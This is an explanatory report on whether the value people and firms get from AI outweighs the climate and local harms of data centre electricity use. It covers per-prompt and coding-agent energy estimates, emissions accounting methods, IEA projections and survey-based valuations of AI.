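# Will the value society places on AI output outweigh the environmental cost of its energy use?

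## What would it mean for AI's value to outweigh its environmental cost?

Artificial intelligence (AI) services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on computers in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. Power plants that burn coal or gas to supply it emit carbon dioxide, which warms the climate, and other pollutants that harm the people who breathe them. The public is divided over whether AI services are worth this damage, and many people who use them oppose building more data centres. In Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, 73.4% reported using AI at least once a month and 62.2% opposed building more data centres in the United States, so at least a third both used AI and opposed more data centres.

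Both tendencies are growing. Major AI providers reported a threefold rise in active users in a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Over roughly seven months of 2026, the share of US adults who call data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54% (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centre development in all but one of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*).

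People can use AI and oppose data centres without contradicting themselves. They may think AI has been worth it so far but that another data centre would not be. Or they may want the same data centre to run on cleaner power or be built in another county. The question "Is it worth it?" could refer to any of these judgements, and each needs different evidence.

### The energy terms

A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers that store and process data, and the equipment that connects, cools and powers them. Servers use around 60% of the electricity in modern data centres, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling uses from about 7% at the most efficient large sites to over 30% at poorly run ones.

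AI uses this electricity for training and inference. Training creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training uses energy once per model, however many people go on to use it, while the total energy used for inference rises with every request. The IEA's 2026 report, quoted in the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, found that the balance had "already shifted decisively from training to inference".

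Household electricity use is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 1,000-watt heater uses one kWh in an hour, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh. Data centres, including the many that have little to do with AI, used 485 TWh in 2025. The size of a single site is usually given in megawatts (MW), which measure how fast it uses electricity. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, while a large AI site can draw over 100 MW, which the IEA equates to the consumption of 100,000 households. A site drawing a constant 100 MW would use about 0.9 TWh in a year.

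The same AI task can do much more environmental damage in one place than in another, because the carbon intensity of electricity depends on how it is generated. Carbon intensity is the weight of carbon dioxide that power plants emit for each kilowatt-hour they supply. A coal plant emits roughly a kilogram, an efficient gas plant less than half of that, and wind, solar and nuclear plants almost nothing while they run.

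### One task, with its price, its value and its damage

Suppose a small business owner asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, to reconcile a month of invoices. The owner would pay up to $5 for the job. The provider charges $1 and spends 80 cents, including electricity, to supply it. The task uses 1 kWh from a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kWh. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic.

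The owner gains $4, the difference between the task's value and its price, which economists call consumer surplus. The provider makes 20 cents. But the 400 grams of carbon dioxide do some harm to people all over the world, and the plant's other pollutants do some harm to people downwind. These harms are an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and is not included in the price. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) see this pattern across much of the industry, where costs fall on people who do not share in the gains.

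Economists measure climate damage in money using the social cost of carbon, the estimated present value of all the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. At an assumed $100 a tonne, 400 grams do 4 cents of damage. The figure per tonne depends on the future one expects. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) estimates $84 for 2025 using a standard model of the economy and climate, and $61 with a modest AI boost to growth, because in the model AI also helps societies adapt to warming. If local air pollution does another 2 cents of damage, the owner gains $4 from the invoice task, the provider gains 20 cents and everybody else loses 6 cents, so society is $4.14 better off.

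The $5 can't be observed directly, but one way to estimate it is to ask people how much they would want in return for going without. The smallest payment they would take to give up something they already have is their willingness to accept. In the surveys behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, people say whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for $10, for $100, for $200. Anyone who gives up the tools also stops paying for them, and will take that saving into account. So if a subscriber who pays $20 a month would accept no less than $60, their consumer surplus is $60 and the service is worth $80 to them in total.

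Some costs fit this scheme badly. Faivre and Cen count higher electricity bills near data centres among AI's externalities. But when new demand raises power prices, households lose and power producers gain, so much of the loss is a transfer that cancels out across society as a whole. It still matters a great deal to the households. AI also has environmental costs beyond energy. Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* that John Sterman, a management professor at MIT who models AI's effect on the climate, also pointed to water use and the demand for critical metals.

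### Worth it, wanted, allowed

The invoice example answers the welfare question, which is whether the total benefit of AI output exceeds the total damage from its energy use, regardless of who benefits and who is harmed. The market question is whether paid and unpaid use of AI keeps growing despite that damage. The political question is whether voters and governments allow the data centres and power plants that AI needs. An answer to one of these questions need not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did.

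Suppose a coal-powered service generates short videos. Each video costs 80 cents to make, sells for 82 cents and is worth 84 cents to the customer, but making it does 10 cents of damage to other people. The company and the customer each gain 2 cents, and sales may grow for years, yet each video leaves society 6 cents worse off. Growing use is good evidence that people want a product at its price, but when that price omits a cost, growing use is not evidence that the product's value exceeds its full cost.

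Suppose a data centre would bring customers on several continents hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while one rural county would bear the noise, new power lines and larger bills. If the county board turns the project down, it may reject something well worth its damage, because the people who would gain have no vote. The opposite can happen when a regional government welcomes a plant for its tax revenue and the smoke drifts over the border. Some uses of AI, such as flood warnings for farmers who cannot afford to pay for them, would easily do more good than harm but will never find much of a market.

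A favourable answer to the welfare question means only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. The winners may never compensate the losers, and it is hard to see how they could when the harm falls on people decades from now.

At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI output that does not improve health, education and the like, TechRadar reported. He was in effect predicting that political support for AI will depend on whether it makes people better off. That may hold in the long run, but Verasight's respondents are some evidence against it in the short run, since many of them evidently find AI useful enough to use every month and still want construction to stop.

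### Worth it compared with what?

Even within the welfare question, people who seem to disagree are often making different comparisons.

The total test compares all AI with no AI. AI passes if its combined benefits exceed all the damage it does. A product can pass by a wide margin because a minority of its uses are extremely valuable. The test is useful for judging, as a historian might, whether AI as a whole was a mistake. It is less helpful for decisions, because hardly anyone gets to choose between all AI and none.

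The marginal test applies to the next use. If competition drives the price in the invoice example down to the provider's cost of 80 cents, a customer who values a task at 83 cents will buy it. The task's true cost, including the damage, is 86 cents, so the sale does 3 cents of net harm. Every sale to a customer who values the task at between 80 and 86 cents also does net harm, though the total net value stays large and positive because of customers like the first one. The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the damage, which Faivre and Cen discuss for AI. Here, a tax of 6 cents a task would stop exactly the harmful sales.

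Much AI use is covered by a flat subscription or paid for by an employer, so an extra request costs the user nothing, and it may be worth almost nothing. In 2026, companies including Meta and Amazon ranked employees internally by how much AI they used, and Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, described staff who gave AI useless tasks to climb the rankings. The companies soon dropped the rankings. This episode doesn't show how much AI use is wasted, but it does show that a tool can be very valuable overall while someone's next use of it is a pure loss.

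What counts as "the next use" also depends on who is deciding. For a person typing a request, the model is already trained, so only the energy used for inference counts. For a company deciding whether to train another model, the training energy counts in full. For a county board, the next unit is an entire data centre that will run for decades, so the board has to guess the value of uses that nobody has thought of yet.

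The remaining comparison is between AI as it runs today and the same AI on cleaner power. If the invoice task could run on wind power for 2 cents more, and this cut the damage from 6 cents to half a cent, society would gain 3.5 cents from the switch. The $4.14 doesn't affect this gain, because the owner gets the invoices done either way. So a person can accept every claim about AI's benefits and still object to the gas turbine next to the data centre. To answer that objection, a defender of the turbine has to show that clean power would cost too much or take too long to build.

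A model by Ye and colleagues roughly illustrates how much these comparisons can differ. Under today's weak climate policy, the climate costs that AI causes cancel about a fifth of its economic gains if AI resembles earlier information technology, and about a quarter if it sets off something like a new industrial revolution. AI passes the total test in both cases. With the best possible carbon tax, the share falls to about 4% in the first case and 1% in the second, so most of the damage in the model is avoidable, which the total test doesn't measure. This comparison covers more than clean power for data centres, because the tax applies to the whole economy and the damage includes emissions from the extra growth AI causes as well as from computing.

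### Wanting a thing and being better off for it

All of these calculations measure benefit by people's own valuations. This is the usual practice in economics, and letting somebody else decide what people ought to value has obvious problems. But what people would pay for something can differ from how much good it does them.

Social media is the clearest example of what Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call a product market trap, a product that many people feel pressed to use because others do, but would prefer did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* describes their experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, who were asked how much they would need to be paid to switch off TikTok for four weeks. Users wanted $55 on average to quit alone, and $39 when told that the other participants at their university would also be asked to quit. When offered the option of switching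 it off for all participants at their university, themselves included, the average user was willing to pay $24 for it. The researchers also asked users who wished a platform gone why they stayed on it. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, given as the main reason by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. The journal version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), finds that the welfare effect of TikTok and Instagram is positive on the standard measure but negative once harm to non-users is included.

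This matters for how economists value AI, because the Stanford question about going without AI tools for a month is about quitting alone. If students use chatbots partly because their classmates do, or firms partly because their rivals do, the answers will overstate what AI adds for everyone together. The size of this effect remains unclear. Not all apps create this trap, since only 5% of the students would have preferred a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison. Using AI to debug a program or translate a letter seems more like using Maps, while using it to keep up with competitors in writing job applications seems more like using TikTok.

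A user can also misjudge how a product affects them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) finds lower well-being among people who use chatbots for companionship, especially the heaviest users. The study acknowledges that lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots, so the finding does not prove harm, but it is a reason for caution about the value these users place on chatbots.

Researchers can sometimes measure the benefit of AI directly instead of relying on valuations. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with AI and some without, and then took tests with no help. Access to AI raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. This is better evidence of a real benefit than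 any answer about willingness to accept. But comparing the gain with the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide still requires deciding how much money a better test score is worth.

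## How much electricity does AI use, and how much does it emit?

The invoice task in the invented example used one kilowatt-hour. A typical chatbot question uses about 1/4,000 of that, while a long session with a coding agent can use nearly a kilowatt-hour or more. Any estimate of AI's energy use therefore depends heavily on which kinds of use it covers.

### A typical chatbot prompt

Google has published the most thorough measurement of an ordinary request. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. A watt-hour is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour, and 0.24 Wh would run a television for about nine seconds.

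The team recorded the power draw of the machines that serve Gemini and divided it by the number of prompts. The accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic, used 0.14 Wh per prompt. The ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh, machines that Google keeps idle in case demand surges used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion together used another 0.02 Wh. Many earlier studies counted only the accelerators. Using that narrower method, Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*, estimate 0.10 Wh for the same prompt, a figure they consider far too low.

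Google's figure leaves out the energy used to train the models, store data, carry the prompt over networks to Google and power the user's phone or laptop. It also covers only text, not pictures or videos.

The reported figure is a median. The team worked out the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They avoided the mean because a small share of prompts, such as very long ones, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical user, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give the total energy used. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 150 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh, while the mean is about 1.7 Wh, roughly seven times as high.

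Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt depends on its accounting method. Elsworth and colleagues used market-based accounting, multiplying the energy by 94 grams of CO2 per kWh, Google's 2024 average after counting the clean power it had contracted to buy. Location-based accounting would instead use the average for the local grids that supplied Google's data centres, which was 345 grams. On Google's method, electricity accounts for 0.023 grams and hardware manufacturing for 0.010. The location-based total would be about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much. Even at that rate, ten thousand prompts would emit just under a kilogram, about as much as a coal plant emits to generate one kilowatt-hour.

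Other figures for ordinary chatbot use in 2025 are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh but did not explain how the figure was calculated. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh.

### Eight weeks with a coding agent

In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy used by his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code logs every model call locally, with the exact number of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Between 31 May and 25 July, his 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. His best estimate is that these calls used about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, or about 600 times Google's median.

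The token count is so high because the model receives the whole conversation again each time the agent runs a command or opens a file. About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cache reads, which are tokens the model had already processed, so the system could reload the intermediate results instead of computing them again. Text the model wrote made up about 0.4%.

The log records exact token counts but not energy use, so every figure in kilowatt-hours is converted from tokens. Hausfather's main estimate uses rates from Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a white paper from Watershed, a company that sells carbon accounting software. For the largest cloud companies, they suggest 0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens, plus 10% for cooling and other overhead. They give no rate for cache reads. Hausfather assumed 10%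 of the rate for fresh input, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for cache reads as for fresh input.

Hausfather's figure of 170 kWh can be roughly reproduced with rounded numbers. About 3.07 billion cache reads, each assumed to use a tenth of the energy of a fresh input token, take 98 kWh. About 115 million new input tokens add 37 kWh, and 13 million output tokens add 12 kWh. Overhead brings the total to a little over 160 kWh. Cache reads make up two-thirds of this total, and uncertainty about their energy use accounts for nearly all of the published range. If a cache read takes 1% of the energy of fresh input, the total falls to about 65 kWh, and if it takes 25%, the total rises to about 325 kWh.

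The rates themselves are also uncertain. Bistline and colleagues derived theirs from Google's 0.24 Wh by assuming that the median Gemini prompt involves about 500 tokens, a number Google has not published. If the true number is 1,000, the rates halve, and so does Hausfather's estimate. His estimate scales Google's measurement up to a much heavier kind of use, so the two don't contradict each other. Bistline and colleagues also warn that their method will tend to underestimate agents' energy use, because a fixed rate per token ignores that each token takes more energy as the conversation grows longer.

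Hausfather also ran his tokens through two other methods. One comes from *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), which starts from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used 40 Wh for a query of about 100,000 tokens. Couch then divided that energy among types of token in proportion to Anthropic's prices. An output token costs five times as much as an input token, so Couch assumed it also uses five times the energy. Couch calls this napkin math and concedes that prices reflect business strategy. With the same rounding as before, Couch's rates give about 200 kWh for Hausfather's tokens. The second method, a tool called claude-carbon, also infers energy from prices. All three central estimates assume that a cache read uses about a tenth as much energy as fresh input, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

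Couch made one external check on the rates. At about 75 Wh per dollar spent, Anthropic's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion at the time would imply that its inference drew an average of about 85 megawatts. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated more than 80 megawatts from Anthropic's data centre capacity. The test is loose, but it suggests that the rates are not wrong by a factor of ten.

How people use agents varies at least as much as the conversion rates do. Couch's median session used 41 Wh, and Hausfather's used around 600 Wh because he was running large data analyses with several agents at once. He says he probably uses agents far more heavily than most people. Even at his pace, a year of use would take about 1.1 megawatt-hours, a tenth of what an average US household uses in a year. At the US grid's average carbon intensity, that would emit about 370 kg of CO2, which is roughly half the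 emissions of a return flight between San Francisco and New York and 2% of an average American's yearly total.

### Why published estimates are so far apart

According to Bistline and colleagues, electricity use varies more than 100-fold between types of AI task. Hausfather gives a range of more than 100,000-fold, from thousandths of a watt-hour for classifying a piece of text to 50–500 Wh for an agent that makes 5 to 50 calls to a leading model. Much of this variation is real. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, use about 30 times as much energy on average as standard models.

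But estimates also differ widely for the same work. Two measurements of the energy use of one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differed by a factor of six. Much of the variation arises because benchmarks typically run a model on isolated hardware, one request at a time, whereas commercial services process many requests together and reuse earlier results. Bistline and colleagues cite research on open models that found such benchmarks overstate the energy used for inference by 4 to 20 times.

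To show how much the method matters, they used a hypothetical small financial company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model and processes 17.6 billion tokens. The table gives the company's yearly emissions under each method, including the benchmark result that Bistline adds in *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*.

| Method | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year |
|---|---|
| Energy from a standard benchmark | 54 |
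| Money spent, times an average for the data processing industry | 13.4 |
| Tokens, at one average rate and the US average grid | 9.1 |
| Input and output tokens separately, on the regional grid | 5.4 (3.7 market-based) |
| Google's published figures for Gemini | 4.5 (3.2 market-based) |

The highest estimate is about 17 times the lowest. In this example, better data give lower estimates, but Bistline and colleagues note that better data could give higher estimates for a company whose provider runs on a dirty grid.

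Training is the least certain part of the calculation, because an analyst has to divide its one-off emissions among all the tokens the model will ever process. Bistline and colleagues assume that training emits 10,000 tonnes and that the model processes 100 trillion tokens, which makes training responsible for 1.8 of the 5.4 tonnes. Training would make up 5% of the company's footprint if the model processed ten times as many tokens, and 83% if it processed a tenth as many. No developer of a leading model publishes how many tokens a model processes over its lifetime.

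The 10,000-tonne estimate may well be too low, because it comes from Llama 3.3, a much smaller model than today's best, and covers only the final training run. Developers also use electricity on many experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial versions. In *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) list whether estimates count one run or all of this work as a main reason they disagree.

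### The total for all data centres

The IEA, the usual source for totals, expects data centres' electricity use to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. World electricity use was 28,200 TWh in 2025 and should reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA forecast in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres therefore used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 and would use nearly 3% in 2030. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, while all electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

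AI accounts for only part of this, so the IEA tracks "AI-focused" data centres separately. Their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. *Powering the Digital Economy*, by IEA analyst Natalie Kauf (2026), shows use by conventional data centres growing by about 40% over the same period. These growth rates imply that AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025, a third of the total, and will use about 500 TWh in 2030, just over half. These figures only approximate AI's electricity use, because conventional data centres also do some AI work.

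Chatbot prompts of the kind Google measured cannot account for 170 TWh. At 0.24 Wh each, that would take almost two trillion prompts a day, or more than 200 for every person alive. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year. About 150 million people using agents as heavily as Hausfather would use 170 TWh. The rest of the electricity goes to training and research, agents and reasoning models, and making images and video, but nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Whether efficiency gains can hold the total down as these heavier uses spread depends on demand as much as engineering.

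Data centres are also concentrated in some countries, where they use a larger share of electricity than the world average. In the United States they used about 5% of electricity in 2025, and EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, expects 9% to 17% by 2030, according to Bistline and colleagues.

The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be about 2% of the world's power-sector emissions and a little under 1% of the roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide the world emits from energy each year. Data centres' electricity use would double by 2030 and keep growing, while their emissions would take until 2035 to double, so the IEA assumes that each kilowatt-hour will become cleaner.

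That assumption has become harder to judge. The IEA, which released its newest *World Energy Outlook* on 19 November 2026, stresses the "profound uncertainty" created by the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz (Evans, 2026, *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*). In the outlook, it also warns that investment in data centres is pushing grids towards their limits (金融界, 2026, *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”*). Data centres are far from the only new load on grids, as the IEA projects that cooling, mostly air conditioning, will account for more than 40% of the growth in world energy demand to 2035.

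### Which emissions belong to a kilowatt-hour?

If emissions double to 350 million tonnes, they must be about 175 million now. Dividing that by 485 TWh gives about 360 grams per kWh, close to the US grid average of 341 and almost four times Google's market-based 94. The gap comes from two separate disagreements about how to count.

Estimates of a data centre's emissions depend on whether they use the grid's average or marginal emissions. Suppose that nuclear and wind plants supply 60% of a region's power, and gas plants, which emit 400 grams of CO2 per kWh, supply the rest. The average is 160 grams per kWh. If a 100 MW data centre opens, the nuclear plants are already at full capacity and the wind farms can't produce more on demand, so the gas plants burn more fuel and each extra kWh adds 400 grams. If the data centre runs at full power for a year, its emissions are about 140,000 tonnes by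 the average method and 350,000 tonnes by the marginal method.

Over a longer period, marginal emissions also depend on what energy companies build to meet the new demand. They could fall close to zero if the demand leads a company to build a wind farm that it would not otherwise have built, but they stay near 400 if it leads to a new gas plant. Bistline and colleagues think this long-run marginal rate may suit data centres best, because their growth is changing what energy companies build, but analysts rarely use it and disagree about how to estimate it. Most academic studies use the average rate, which is the easiest to find.

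To weigh AI's value against its environmental harm, we need to know how much a data centre adds to emissions. The right measure is the marginal rate, which is the emissions per unit of the extra electricity generated to supply it. The usual figures use the grid's average rate, which is a reasonable way to divide existing emissions among customers but could be too low where gas plants meet new demand.

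The second disagreement is about how to count clean power contracts. Meta reports that training Llama 3.3 emitted 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how much Meta's purchases cut emissions. A long-term contract that lets a developer finance a new solar farm cuts emissions, but buying certificates from a wind farm that would have run anyway does not. Both can lower the market-based figure. Timing also matters, since a company can buy enough solar power to match its yearly use while its data centre runs on gas every night.

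The choice between market-based and location-based accounting affects the trend in Google's emissions as well as the level. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's market-based emissions from electricity fell between 2023 and 2024, even though its electricity use grew, because the market-based rate dropped by 30%. The location-based rate dropped by only about 6%, from 366 to 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, so Google's location-based emissions rose if its electricity use grew by more than about 6%.

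Gas plants on a data centre's own site cause a further problem because grid averages miss this behind-the-meter generation, which never passes through the public grid. About 30% of planned data centre capacity in the United States includes on-site generation, and nearly three-quarters of that generation would run on natural gas, according to a survey that Bistline and colleagues cite. On-site gas projects in development in the US total 47 GW, according to Kauf, but only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

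One gigawatt of efficient gas power running all year emits about 3.5 million tonnes of CO2. If all 15 to 27 GW ran constantly, they would emit 50 to 95 million tonnes a year, or roughly 30% to 55% of today's 175 million. The real figure would probably be lower, because the IEA finds that a reliable on-site supply needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand, so some of it would sit idle. Estimates that use the regional average for one of these sites could still be far off. Bistline and colleagues, for example, use 282 grams per kWh for the part of the eastern United States that includes Virginia, while even an efficient gas plant emits about 400.

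### Chips, buildings and water

AI also causes embodied emissions, the carbon emitted in making chips and servers and building data centres. Making one of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, a common AI chip, emits about 164 kg of CO2-equivalent, and the servers, networks and buildings around it add another 25% to 40%, according to figures that Bistline and colleagues collected. Running the chip at full power for about a month on the average US grid emits as much as making it. Companies keep these chips for several years, so electricity causes most of the emissions, and embodied emissions make up only 4% to 11% of the invented financial company's footprint.

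Hardware manufacturing's share of emissions rises as electricity gets cleaner. It makes up about 30% of Google's market-based figure for a Gemini prompt, but would be about 11% on a location-based count. If data centres switched entirely to clean power, manufacturing would account for most of the remaining emissions.

Water use is also hard to compare between studies. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that cooling the data centre evaporates 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, for a median Gemini prompt. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token reply, about 170 times as much, but its figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which covers much more than on-site cooling. Power plants also use water, and Bistline and colleagues say nobody publishes regional data detailed enough to assign it properly. At Google's rate of 1.15 litres per kWh, Hausfather's eight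 weeks of coding would have evaporated somewhat less than 200 litres on site, roughly an eighth of the 1,600 litres an average American uses in a day.

Such totals are little help in judging whether a particular town can spare the water. In February 2026, residents of Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, protested against the industry's water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Google has said that new data centres in places with scarce water will use air cooling in normal operation. This saves water but uses more electricity than water cooling, which companies choose partly to keep their energy use down.

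### What companies do not publish

Google publishes the energy used by its median text prompt, but no mean, no figures for individual models, no token count and nothing on the energy for training Gemini. Meta publishes emissions for training each Llama model, but leaves out cooling, the other processors in the servers and the manufacture of the hardware. Amazon's cloud business gives customers emissions by service and region, but not per token, and Microsoft's emissions tool doesn't separate the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts from its other services. OpenAI has offered little beyond Altman's 0.34 Wh, and Anthropic had published no figure per prompt or per token when Hausfather wrote in August 2026. An index that Stanford researchers compiled in December 2025 found that the vast majority of leading models came with no meaningful environmental information.

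Companies have commercial reasons not to publish energy and usage data, because energy per token reveals a lot about costs and lifetime token counts reveal how much a model sells. Bistline and colleagues argue that companies would still gain from publishing, since outside estimates have usually been too high. Their strongest example is a Google team's 2021 study of training emissions. Using data on Google's actual chips, buildings and power supply, the team arrived at a figure 88 times lower than an earlier outside estimate.

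Most of this evidence comes from Google, which runs some of the most efficient data centres in the industry. Companies with worse figures have less reason to publish them, so the published figures may not represent the rest of the industry. Anyone who estimates an agent's energy use from the published figure for a chat prompt will also get a number that is far too low. The most useful missing figure is probably the energy used by a cache read, which any of these companies could measure but outsiders must infer from price lists.

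## How much do people and firms value what AI produces?

Companies can meter the energy a prompt uses, but they can't directly measure what the answer is worth to the user. Prices are also a poor guide, because about three-quarters of American AI users have no paid subscription. The remaining option is to survey users about how much money they would accept to give up AI, which economists call their "willingness to accept."

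### The price of a month without AI

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Felix Eggers, Sophia Kazinnik and David Nguyen surveyed about 1,500 US users of generative AI in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab published the surveys in April 2026. The economists offered each person a single payment to give up AI tools for a month, and each person answered yes or no. They drew the amount at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

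Somebody who refuses $50 reveals only that they value the month at more than $50. But because the offers are assigned at random, the share of people who refuse each amount estimates the share of all users who value the month at more than that amount. Seven offers give seven points on a demand curve.

To join the points, the economists fitted a standard S-shaped curve, the logistic function Λ, to the logarithm of the offer p:

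Probability of accepting p = Λ(α + β ln p)

The data determine the two constants, α and β. The median valuation, the offer that half of users would accept, is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer, from $0 to the highest offer of $500. This works because a user who values the month at $80 refuses every offer below $80, and so adds $80 to the total that is averaged across users.

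Finally, the economists multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. They estimated the number of users by multiplying the adult population aged 18 to 64, about 206 million, by the 56% of adults who use generative AI according to a separate survey. In March 2026 that gave $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12, or $172 billion a year.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation, per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
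| Median valuation, per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $20 billion from new users, and the rest from the two rising together. Growth since then has come from new users. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the total at $183 billion, although individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the number of users must have grown by more than 6% in four months. The small fall in valuations could be noise, but it fits the usual expectation that late adopters value a product less than early ones.

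### A minority holds most of the value

In March, the mean value users placed on a month of AI was $124.50, almost eleven times the median. The published mean and median are enough to reconstruct the fitted curve (β is about 0.41). On this curve, about a quarter of users would give up AI for a month for $1, and another quarter would turn down $200. Nearly half of the mean comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500. If every user valued AI as the median user does, the yearly total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

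Figures from a 2024 survey that Collis has presented show the same pattern. In that survey, 44% of users would have accepted $1 to give up access, while 12% refused $400. Raising the offer from $55 to $150 persuaded almost no additional users.

Frequency of use predicts these differences best. In the March survey, the median valuation was $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent users with otherwise similar characteristics, $9 higher for people who used AI for work, and only about $3 higher for subscribers. Whether someone pays for a subscription is therefore a poor guide to how much they value the product.

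The mean is the right figure for judging welfare because it counts a large gain to a few people in full. The median matters more for politics because each voter in a county has one vote, and half of the AI users among them would give up AI for a month for the price of a sandwich.

### How far to trust the total

Nobody in these surveys received money or lost access to anything, and people often name higher sums when no real payment is at stake. The economists acknowledge this hypothetical bias but argue that it probably affected each wave in the same way, which makes the rise from $116 billion to $172 billion more reliable than either figure. That seems fair, but a comparison with environmental damage requires the total value, which is less reliable than the rise.

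The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and are probably more at ease with digital tools than most people. The economists set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity but not for education, and 56% of the March sample had at least a bachelor's degree, far above the national share. However, they found no clear link between having a degree and a person's valuation, and taking the number of users from an outside survey reduces the problem.

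The $500 limit lowers the mean, because anyone who would refuse even $5,000 counts as valuing the month at $500. The economists treat this as a reason to think their total is conservative. But the reconstructed curve implies that about 17% of people would refuse $500, while only 12% of those offered it did. This overestimate raises the mean, in the range that contributes most to it, so the net error could go either way.

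Some other omissions probably make the total too low. People might value a year of access to AI at more than twelve times a month of access, since they can often postpone a month's work. The total also covers only the United States.

The economists compare their total with the roughly $14 billion that consumers worldwide spent on generative AI in 2025, and conclude that users keep most of the benefit. They don't count what firms gain. Some of that gain is probably already in the survey answers, because 49% of respondents used AI for their jobs, and a programmer who refuses $500 to give up AI may be thinking of how it helps them at work, so adding the consumer total to an estimate of firms' productivity gains would count part of the value twice.

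### What firms pay

Businesses have taken up AI much faster than consumers. Anthropic had a revenue run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate extrapolates recent sales to a full year, so it is higher than the revenue Anthropic has actually received. Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025, including $17 billion in the third quarter, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

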